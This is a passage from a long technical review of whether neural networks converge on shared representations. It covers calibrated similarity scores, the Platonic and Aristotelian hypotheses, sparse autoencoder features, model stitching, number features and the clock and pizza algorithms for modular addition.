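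Depth inflates scores too, because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and doubling both depths gives 3,072. The highest of 3,072 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 768. The expected gap between the highest and the average chance score is at most proportional to √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of pairs, so it grows slowly. Larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, so both effects inflate their scores.

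Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by random pairing. They apply each shuffle to every layer and then take the maximum again. Correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum works less well. In tests on random data, the resulting scores still rose with depth.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of models, each matching one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on rotating one set of points onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbor overlap, it stayed near 0.85, as expected for a score whose chance level is about 1 percent regardless of network size.

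Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs that lie close together. It showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how near they are. The group's revised claim is only that networks converge on local neighborhoods. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. They present it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, and say their results show an absence of evidence for global convergence.

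That caution is warranted. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than one of 0.86 but still positive. These correlations measure only whether similarity grows with ability, not how much similarity there is. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that calibrated CKA on the same 1,024 pictures reaches 0.82 when long captions replace Wikipedia's short ones.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. They derive the CKA that two layers should reach when the inputs are paired at random:

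expected CKA = √(*r*_A · *r*_B) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of inputs and *r* is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which it spreads the inputs. If both layers spread 1,024 inputs evenly, the chance level is about 0.01 for 10 directions and 0.49 for 500. The chance level can therefore differ greatly between layers of the same network, even if they all have the same width.

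This matters because the layers with the highest chance level may not have the highest real score. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest real score | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Highest chance level at any pair of layers | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Calibrated score | 0.30 / 0.80 ≈ 0.38 | 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 0.27 |

The larger model has the better match, but its calibrated score is lower because another pair of its layers has a high chance level. If the pair that scored 0.60 has a chance level of 0.20, calibrating it against its own chance level would give 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

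Shi and colleagues then measured how closely CKA follows size in four families of language models. A value of 1 means that CKA always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
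| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the chance level. Fixing the layers in advance, at either the middle or the last layer of each model, did not change the sign of the calibrated trend in any of the four families. The paper concludes from this that global convergence remains an open question.

Their evidence has weaknesses, most of which they report themselves. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend would appear by chance one time in six. They also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. For LLaMA-1, then, a mismatch between layers like the one in the invented example can't be the whole explanation.

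Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before they scale each vector to unit length, and most later studies of the same models do too. When Shi and colleagues compared the middle layers of BLOOMZ models without clipping, the CKA trend changed from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbor overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Clipping may well be the right choice, since a few extreme entries can dominate every distance. But neighbor overlap is the measure that both sides treat as robust, and here the direction of its trend depends on a step that most readers would overlook.

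The objection to raw CKA still holds, and nobody in the dispute defends a rise in uncorrected scores as evidence of convergence. The further claim that *only* neighborhoods converge has weaker support, because the calibrated trend depends on how researchers choose the layers.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In a collection of 1,024 items, a picture's ten nearest neighbors are the nearest 1 percent, and they may not be very near. A picture of a red sports car and its caption might both have a truck as their nearest neighbor because the collection has no other vehicle. In a collection of a million items, the nearest neighbor in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbor in the language model might be a caption that names the same make of car. The two models would then have different nearest neighbors, even though both are good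 matches.

*Back into Plato's Cave* tests whether a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, still agree in larger collections. The team kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but searched for their nearest neighbors among up to 15 million items. The overlap between the two models' neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when counting the 10 nearest, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when counting only the nearest one.

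An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the overlap expected by chance, because two random sets of ten items from a collection of 15 million almost never share any. Koepke and colleagues reply that exceeding chance is not the issue, because two identical representations would agree completely in a collection of any size.

They also checked whether any two models would show the same drop. At *k* = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes had an overlap between 0.59 and 0.62 in collections of up to a million items, and two DINOv2 models had one between 0.35 and 0.45. Overlap within a modality at most halved, while overlap between pictures and text fell about fiftyfold. This control somewhat favours high overlap, because models from one family have similar designs and training data. However, DINOv2 and CLIP, which come from different developers, also kept much more of their overlap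 than the cross-modal pairs did. Changing the vision model, the language model or the layers did not prevent the drop, and neither did replacing a million Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions averaging 478 words.

If *k* grows with the collection to cover the nearest 1 percent of items, the overlap hardly changes. Similarly, among a million items, better language models no longer align better with DINOv2 at *k* = 10, but they do at *k* = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original study measured agreement about broad categories. They extend this conclusion to the Aristotelian hypothesis because the neighborhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local also contain the nearest 1 percent.

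Shi and colleagues object that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. Holding *k* fixed while the collection grows makes the neighborhoods smaller, so the test becomes stricter. They repeated the experiment on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, with these results at *k* = 10:

| Models compared | Typical change in overlap when the collection doubles |
|---|---|
| Vision with language | Falls by about 33 percent |
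| Two vision models | Falls by about 14 percent |
| Two Pythia models with different random starts | Falls by less than 1 percent |
| Unrelated models | Falls by 50 percent |

The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed *k* gives a finer test in a larger collection, and they use it for that reason. The figures from Shi and colleagues support them on the main point, since agreement between vision and language fades much faster than agreement between two vision models. The reply does show that 0.135 and 0.008 measure different quantities, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the models have less in common than the first study found. The models agree about as well as before on broad neighborhoods, but poorly on close ones.

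Some of the drop may also come from the data, because in a large collection many captions fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding computer-generated pictures until each caption had twelve. Neighbor overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because a picture's nearest neighbors were now mostly other pictures for the same caption. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 throughout. They accept that this part of the decline comes from a fault in the measure and does not show that the models disagree.

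### Coarse categories and fine order

To find out what vision and language models agree on, Koepke and colleagues had a model describe photographs from ImageNet at several lengths, from a single sentence to more than a thousand words. If vision and language models disagreed only because captions leave things out, longer captions should close the gap. Alignment improved at first, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words and stayed well below the agreement between two vision models or two language models.

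The apparent size of the remaining gap depends on the score. Pairs of vision and language models reach 83 to 92 percent of the agreement found between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent with RSA. CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which the inputs vary most, while RSA counts the order of every pair of distances equally.

Koepke and colleagues tested this explanation by rebuilding each representation from its main directions of variation, adding one at a time. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, barely fell as directions were added, so the later directions are not simply noise. Each kind of model seems to organize the detail consistently, but in its own way. Results for eleven other language models were similar.

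In their summary, the two modalities share coarse categories but arrange the fine structure differently. They describe this as two overlapping *Umwelten*, in Uexküll's sense. The experiment with three directions supports the summary well.

Another of their results fits it less well. They computed RSA separately within each category, for example among photographs of one dog breed, and found that agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 percent of that between vision models. For the arrangement of whole categories, their agreement was 0.79, about 84 percent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this comparison, vision and language models agree on order within a category nearly as well as on how the categories relate. It would be more accurate to say that fine-grained order partly carries over but the closest matches mostly do not.

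### Relations without distances

Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only one shows a trend, either difference could be responsible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two differences with a measure that is global but ignores exact distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the earlier example, with a beagle at 0, a wolf at 1, a fire engine at 10 and an ambulance at 11, the tree links the beagle to the wolf, the wolf to the fire engine, and the fire engine to the ambulance. To compare two models, You and colleagues counted the links that appear in both trees, regardless of length.

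For all of the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap remained above chance after calibration, and it generally rose with model size. It also closely followed neighbor overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on both local and global relations, contrary to the Aristotelian hypothesis.

The near-perfect correlation is unsurprising because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the example, two of the three links are nearest-neighbor links, and only the link from the wolf to the fire engine shows how the groups connect. In real models, nearest-neighbor links made up about 85 percent of each tree and about 88 percent of the links that two trees had in common. The remaining links, which bridge separate clusters, also matched more often than expected by chance in nearly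 all pairs, so there is some agreement beyond neighborhoods. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement increases with size.

You and colleagues make a stronger case about distances. They kept the same links but gave each a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the two models agreed on its length:

weight = exp(−|log *d*_A − log *d*_B| / τ)

where *d*_A and *d*_B are the lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1, the weight is just the shorter length divided by the longer one. The scores then kept 86 percent of their original value for neighbors and 83 percent for trees. At τ = 0.1 they kept 39 and 35 percent, and at τ = 0.01 less than 6 percent.

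The last figure is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because at τ = 0.01 a 1 percent mismatch in length already reduces a link's weight by nearly two-thirds. Few people would expect a vision model and a language model to agree that closely. You et al. acknowledge that scores must fall as the test gets stricter, and put more emphasis on the trend. As they required closer agreement on distances, the advantage of larger models shrank for both neighbors and trees. That would be surprising if the models were approaching a single set of distances, as the idealized learners of Huh et al. do.

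Real models do not seem to converge globally even in the weaker sense of agreeing on the order of all distances while using different scales. Shi and colleagues prove that this weaker agreement is possible in an idealized setting close to the one that Huh and colleagues analyzed, where two learners with different contrastive objectives end up with the same order of distances but not the same distances. To test real models, they fitted a straight-line relation between the squared distances in a vision model and those in a language model, then allowed any relation that preserved their order. The extra freedom typically explained only about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy, or less. They also trained image networks with the two objectives, and all 64 pairs failed their test of agreement even on neighbors.

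More training data may not make distances agree either. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress data and reconstruct it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs passed their tests of agreement on neighbors, distances or CKA, however many examples they used. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Real networks are far more complicated, but the result shows that a routine training choice can determine whether two networks form similar representations.

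### Newer models and other kinds of data

Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would align more closely with vision models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the 1,024 pairs from the original study, using 19 of its language models and 36 newer ones. They fitted a straight line to the older models and checked whether it predicted how closely the newer ones aligned with DINOv2.

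The trend toward closer alignment with DINOv2 in more able language models did not continue in newer models when ability was measured by four tests of science questions, school mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The trend line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average, and models that outscored the best of the original set were no better aligned with DINOv2. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by common-sense sentence completion or by how well a model predicts Wikipedia text. Both measures are closer to what language models train on, and the second resembles the one Huh and colleagues used for their main result. With calibrated CKA or RSA in place of neighbor overlap, the trend did not continue on any test.

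This is probably the most serious problem for the claim that alignment keeps growing, and Shi and colleagues do not answer it. But the finding has an important limit, because the vision models were four sizes of DINOv2 and a fixed vision model could cap the alignment any language model can reach. The Platonic hypothesis predicts convergence when both the vision and language models improve, and Koepke and colleagues leave that test to future work. Among the original models, too, alignment tracked ability only loosely on some tests. Ability in school mathematics, for example, accounted for only about a third of the variation in alignment.

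Results for video are mixed. Gröger and colleagues found that neighbor overlap with video models rises with language ability, but only for the two larger of the four video models they tested. A study by You and colleagues found the same contrast between relations and distances in 143 pairs of video and language models. In a separate test, Koepke and colleagues found a slight upward trend for video and none for sound. They suggest that the sound captions may have been too short to reveal a trend.

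Most of this evidence comes from old models. Gröger et al. and You et al. tested language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, all available by 2023, and Shi et al. added Pythia, from the same period. Only Koepke et al. tested much newer models: Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3, versions of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The newest of these date from 2025, and the largest have about 70 billion parameters.

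These measurements require the vectors inside a network, which outsiders can compute only if the developer publishes the weights. The companies with the strongest models keep their weights private, so independent researchers cannot check whether alignment in the most capable systems has levelled off, started rising again or declined.

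## Do networks learn the same features and mechanisms?

Most similarity scores compare how two layers arrange their inputs, but layers with different units can produce the same arrangement. Suppose one network has a unit for redness and a unit for roundness, while a second network has one unit for the sum of these responses and one for the difference. The second network's representation is a reflected and enlarged copy of the first's, so CKA and neighbor overlap are both 1. But the second network represents redness as a direction across both units, and neither unit responds to redness alone. Later layers can recover redness by adding the two units' responses.

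*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) distinguishes four things that networks could have in common: their outputs, the steps that produce them, the information in their layers, and individual parts that do the same job. Similarity scores mostly measure shared information. Two networks could contain the same information and still differ in their steps and parts, much as two programs can sort a list by different methods.

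### Matching units one by one

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks with the design of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. The networks learned from the same photographs but started with different random initial weights, and each classified just under 59 percent of the test photographs correctly. For each unit in one network, the team searched the same layer of another for the unit whose activity correlated most strongly with its own.

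In each of the five layers the researchers examined this way, the best-matched pairs of units had correlations near 1, and the worst had about 0.3. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core set of features, but that some rarer features appear in one network and not another. An unmatched unit does not always mean missing information, though. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching leaves one unit unmatched, even if both networks represent faces equally well.

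In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed a more general hypothesis. As Gurnee and colleagues summarize it, features are the basic units of a network, weights connect them into circuits, and the same features and circuits form in many different networks. The claim about features is called feature universality. If the hypothesis holds, researchers could work out a circuit once and look it up when they find it in another model, as chemists look up an element in the periodic table. Otherwise, they would have to start again with every model.

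Dravid and colleagues (2023) found support for it when they searched eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators, for units that respond to the same parts of the same pictures. They called the matching units "Rosetta neurons". According to the essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, these included units for curves, wheels and animal faces. The models differ much more than the four AlexNets did, so the matches are harder to attribute to a common design. But a search for common units can show only that some exist, not how much of each network they make up.

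Gurnee and colleagues measured that share in language models. They took five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random starts, and recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons in place of the real ones to get a baseline. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation exceeded its baseline by more than 0.5.

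In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met the threshold. That is about 1.3 percent, the same share as in a small Pythia model, while the share in the small GPT-2 was 4.2 percent. The threshold is arbitrary, as the team admits, and a lower one would give a higher share. However, the team chose models with the same design and training data to make matches as likely as possible, so networks that differ in more ways probably share fewer neurons.

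The neurons that did recur were usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, one to a comma just before the current word, and another to medical text. They are inactive most of the time and respond strongly when their feature appears. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that more than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

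These low shares are stronger evidence against universal neurons than against universal features. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in one network might respond to medical text and French verbs, while a neuron in another responds to medical text and baseball scores. The two neurons would correlate poorly even though both networks detect medical text. Testing whether features are universal therefore requires separating them first.

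### What sparse autoencoders find

A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It is a small network trained on the activity of one layer of a larger network. Given the layer's vector *x*, it computes

*h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), and then *x̂* = *W*′*h*

where *W*, *b* and *W*′ are learned weights and σ is a simple rule that sets many entries to zero. The list *h* is much longer than *x*. Training brings the reconstruction *x̂* close to *x* while keeping all but a few entries of *h* inactive. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the corresponding column of *W*′ is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction.

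In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare language models. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the most strongly correlated feature in the other. Then they tested whether the paired features' directions are related to each other in similar ways in both models. For example, if the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close in one model, they should be close in the other. They measured this similarity with scores including RSA and SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards directions with little variation.

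Between the middle layers of Google's 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, SVCCA was 0.70 for paired features and 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, but still far above its score of 0.0004 for random pairs. The two models' features are therefore much less similar in how far apart they are than in the main directions along which they vary. Similarity was highest in the middle layers of most models, and features related to some subjects matched especially well. In two small Pythia models, 24 features related to emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

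The scores cover only a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded features for punctuation and blank space, pairs that shared none of their most activating words, and cases where several features matched the same partner. This usually left about 20 percent of the pairs. The shuffling test shows that selection alone did not produce the high scores, since the shuffled pairs contained the same features. But the result supports only a partial match between the models' feature spaces. The models were also closely related, because the method requires models that split text into the same tokens.

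Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the tool itself. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same small Pythia model, with the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired up the 32,768 features in each so that the directions of paired features were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether the algorithm compared rows of *W* or columns of *W*′, and if both comparisons gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

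Only 42 percent of the features were shared. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared 30 percent. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to short fragments inside longer words.

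This weakens the evidence from Lan and colleagues, because comparing two networks' features assumes that each network has a definite set of them for the autoencoder to find. If more than half the features differ between two runs on the same network, a mismatch between two networks may come from the autoencoder. A match is also less informative, because the features that recur may be the ones that autoencoders pick up most easily, and those could be a poor guide to the rest of what the networks compute.

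Lan and colleagues accept that autoencoders find partly different features, and call the shared ones "weakly universal". They claim that the shared features are arranged similarly, which could be true even if the other features differ. This is a fair defense of their result, but it requires giving up the stronger claim that different networks learn the same features.

Another possible reply is that better autoencoders would agree more. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement rises with longer training, and that an older type of autoencoder is more consistent than the newer type they mainly tested. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the older type with fewer features, found more than 90 percent of features in common. But agreement fell as the autoencoders grew. If there were one complete list of features, larger autoencoders should come closer to it and to one another. *Diminishing Returns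 of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, states in its subtitle that functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features.

The strict matching rule may also exaggerate the disagreement. One autoencoder may have a general feature for words that start with L, while another has separate features for "lion" and "lemon". These would fail to match even if both sets carried the same information. Some researchers avoid matching by training a single autoencoder on several models, which produces one list of features for all of them. But because this method is built to find common features, it could miss features unique to one model.

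Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a list of the features the network "truly" uses. The argument from convergence therefore still lacks a reliable count of the features that two networks share.

### What stitching can and cannot show

Stitching, which joins one network's early layers to another's later layers through a small trained map, doesn't need a list of features. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method by joining AlexNet's later layers to the early layers of one of three networks, trained on ImageNet, on photographs of places, or on both. Each hybrid then classified ImageNet photographs, on which the original AlexNet had an error rate of 43 percent.

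| Training photographs for the early layers | Error when joined after layer 1 | After layer 3 | After layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43% | 46% | 50% |
| Places | 43% | 50% | 65% |
| Both | 43% | 47% | 52% |

The error rate was above 99 percent without the trained map. With the map, the first layers were interchangeable regardless of which photographs the networks were trained on, but the fifth layer of the places network worked poorly as a substitute. Lenc and Vedaldi took this to mean that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to a task, which fits the shared-tasks explanation well.

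Bansal and colleagues later found much closer agreement in newer designs. Joining two networks trained from different random starts added at most 3 percentage points of error. Joining a network trained on labelled pictures to one trained without labels added at most 5, although CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Using early layers from an untrained network gave poor results, especially when the join came late, so the small map joining the networks could not by itself explain the low error between trained networks.

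Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a reason to doubt that these results show successful networks extract the same information. A late layer of one network could often feed into a much earlier layer of another with little loss of accuracy. If stitching worked only between matching representations, this should have failed, because the earlier layer normally receives less processed input. They suggested that the map between the layers produces some other representation that happens to lead to the right answers.

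Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this by controlling what each network could learn. They trained one network on gray handwritten digits, so that it could use only shape, and it classified 99 percent of its test images correctly. They trained another on plain patches of color, so that it could use only color. Then they joined the early layers of the color network to the later layers of the digit network through a map trained on color patches. The hybrid classified 100 percent of the color patches correctly, wherever the two were joined, although the patches contained no shapes for the digit layers to use.

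Real photographs gave similar results in the later layers. Smith and colleagues joined the early layers of an ImageNet classifier to the later layers of a network trained to recognize birdsong. When the join came just before the last layer, the hybrid sorted ten kinds of photographs with 88 percent accuracy, while the birdsong network had reached 78 percent on birdsong. They also replaced the early layers with artificial vectors, made by choosing a random center for each category and scattering points around it. From the fourth block of layers onward, the later layers of an ImageNet classifier sorted these vectors with 100 percent accuracy.

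Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds in such cases because the inputs already form well-separated clusters. The map only has to send each cluster to a region that the later layers assign to a single category. It doesn't matter whether the clusters come from color, shape or a random number generator. In another test, the map learned to make a network classify every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9, and so on. Accuracy dropped when the team scattered the artificial points widely enough for the clusters to overlap.

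They reject the explanation that these networks share an understanding of reality, since it is hard to see what random clusters could share with photographs. This removes one common argument for Huh and colleagues' view, because a successful stitch no longer shows that two networks use the same information. It does not refute the view, which rests mainly on neighbor overlap and not on stitching.

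Stitching is still useful, though. When Smith and colleagues joined a photograph network to a birdsong network before the first block of layers, accuracy was only 15 percent, and the artificial clusters also failed at that point. A successful stitch in the early layers of a demanding task is therefore better evidence of shared features than one near the output, where any good classifier has already sorted its inputs into classes.

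*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the image. They then train the map on the resulting images, requiring the hybrid's output to match the second network's response to them. If both networks rely on the same features, the second should also respond to the resulting image much as it does to the original, but if they rely on different features, it may respond as it would to noise.

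They tried this with a network that had learned to classify photographs by a colored pixel planted in each one. Ordinary stitching rated its later layers as highly similar to those of a network trained on normal photographs. Under the stricter test, the similarity soon fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights scored much higher. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs resembled one another more closely than ordinary networks did, which suggests that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The method has been applied only to image classifiers so far, and nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check it against.

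### A shared pattern that only some networks can use

With numbers, researchers know exactly which feature to look for. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In every pretrained model tested, from word-vector methods of the 2010s to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, the vectors for these numbers contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. This looks like good evidence for a universal feature.

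However, the same repeating patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, without any model. As a second test, Fu and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to predict a number's remainder from its vector, such as the remainder after division by 10, which is the number's last digit. They scored the classifier on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy.

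A transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older design, scored about zero after training on the same text, even though its repeating pattern was stronger. A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents each number by

*e*(*n*) = last digit + *B* × (the number without its last digit)

If *B* is 0.001, then 7, 17 and 27 become 7, 7.001 and 7.002, and the last digit is easy to read. If *B* is 1, then 17 and 8 both become 8, and no classifier can tell them apart. The pattern that repeats every ten numbers is equally strong in both cases, because it depends only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit.

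Fu and colleagues then changed the training text to find out where the repeating patterns and the readable last digit come from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the repeating patterns survived but the score for the last digit fell to chance. When they kept the order of the numbers but moved them into unrelated passages, the last-digit score fell from 85 to 29. The frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce the repeating patterns, but a readable last digit depends on how numbers occur with words and with other numbers.

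So the feature that every model shares partly reflects statistical patterns in the text, and the feature that models can use is less widely shared. Accuracy on remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance throughout. Division by 3 is as much a part of arithmetic as division by 5, but it has no special place in the decimal system, so what these models share reflects the way people write numbers as well as arithmetic itself.

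### Two ways to add on a clock

Even networks with the same features may use them differently. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that matches its internal steps. The best-studied example of the difference is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 9 = 5.

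Researchers found that small transformers trained on this task arrange the numbers around circles. If the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1, a network can place *n* at the point (cos θ*n*, sin θ*n*), where θ = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number. Most networks use several circles, each with a different *k*. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that networks can compute the answer from these circles in two different ways.

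The "clock" method adds the two angles. It relies on the identity

cos θ(*a* + *b*) = cos θ*a* cos θ*b* − sin θ*a* sin θ*b*

and a similar one for the sine. The network must multiply entries of the two vectors, which it can do through attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer decide how much weight to give each input. It then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos θ(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct.

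The "pizza" method averages the two points instead. The midpoint between them is

cos(θ(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(θ(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(θ(*a* + *b*)/2))

The part in the large brackets depends only on the sum, and the factor in front only moves the midpoint along a line through the center. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on the same line. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both lie in the direction of half past two. The midpoint for 8 + 9 lies in the direction of half past eight, on the other half of the same line. The network only has to identify the line, as if it were finding the right slices of a pizza. Its score for *c* is roughly

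|cos(θ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Unlike the clock method, the pizza method can't use a single circle to distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the answer is 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The network needs another circle, with the numbers in a different order or spacing, to tell them apart. Researchers can tell which method a network uses because a pizza network's scores depend on the distance between *a* and *b*, while a clock network's do not.

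Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or random starting weights could change which method it learned, and that some networks used both at once. Networks with strong attention tended to use the clock method, and those that gave every input equal weight used the pizza method. A clock network and a pizza network could start from the same circles and reach the same answers. A similarity score for their first layers would then be nearly perfect, even though the steps in between differ.

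In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later proposed that both methods share a common procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, and that all such networks use it. Under the exact theorem, a number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If the first remainder is 2, the number is 2, 5, 8 or 11. If the second is 1, the number is 1, 5 or 9, so it must be 5. On their account, each circle similarly favors a set of candidate answers, and the network combines the circles until one answer stands out.

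The two papers do not contradict each other, since they describe the networks at different levels of detail. But any two correct methods have something in common if described abstractly enough, which is a difficulty for universality. The remainder account is not trivial, because its prediction that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *p* could be wrong. If the account is right, networks share a strategy for modular addition but not all the steps.

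Fu and colleagues found that a small change to the task can determine whether networks converge. They trained transformers on addition with a tokenizer that treats each number up to 999 as a single token. For sums of up to nine digits, the network has to produce the answer in three-digit blocks, each of which is a sum that wraps around at 1,000. All the networks trained on this task developed the same repeating patterns, and the last digits could be read from them almost perfectly. When the sum fits in one token, nothing has to wrap around, and the results varied with the training method and the random start. One network learned the general rule, while another with a different random start never did.

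The number system also affected what the networks learned. Networks trained to add in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. This supports the idea that demanding tasks push networks toward the same solution, but here the demands came partly from the notation.

### The same picture from different insides

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose outputs are almost identical for every possible input. Each small network draws one picture by taking the position of a point as input and giving the color at that point as output. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favorites from a set of random variations. One of these pictures looks like a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network in the usual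 way, by gradually reducing its error, until it drew practically the same skull.

Because the inputs are positions, each internal unit can also be shown as a picture of how strongly it responds at every point. In the Picbreeder network, many of these pictures correspond to meaningful parts or regularities of the skull, such as its left-right symmetry. Changing a single weight can open and close the mouth without changing the rest of the skull. In the conventionally trained network, the pictures look like irregular patchworks, and changing a weight tends to distort several parts of the skull at once.

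Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. No test of the finished picture would reveal this defect. They hypothesize that large models may have the same defect, which could make it harder for them to generalize, be creative and keep learning.

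The experiment clearly shows that networks with matching outputs can have different mechanisms, but it is limited evidence about large models. The networks are tiny, each draws only one picture, and the Picbreeder networks got their structure from a long search guided by human choices. Having to handle millions of varied examples may push a network more strongly toward representing a regularity once and reusing it. The comparison also doesn't show that two conventionally trained networks would differ from each other. Both could be fractured in much the same way, and their similarity would then be stronger evidence about the training method than about skulls.

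## Does the agreement come from the world or from shared data and design?

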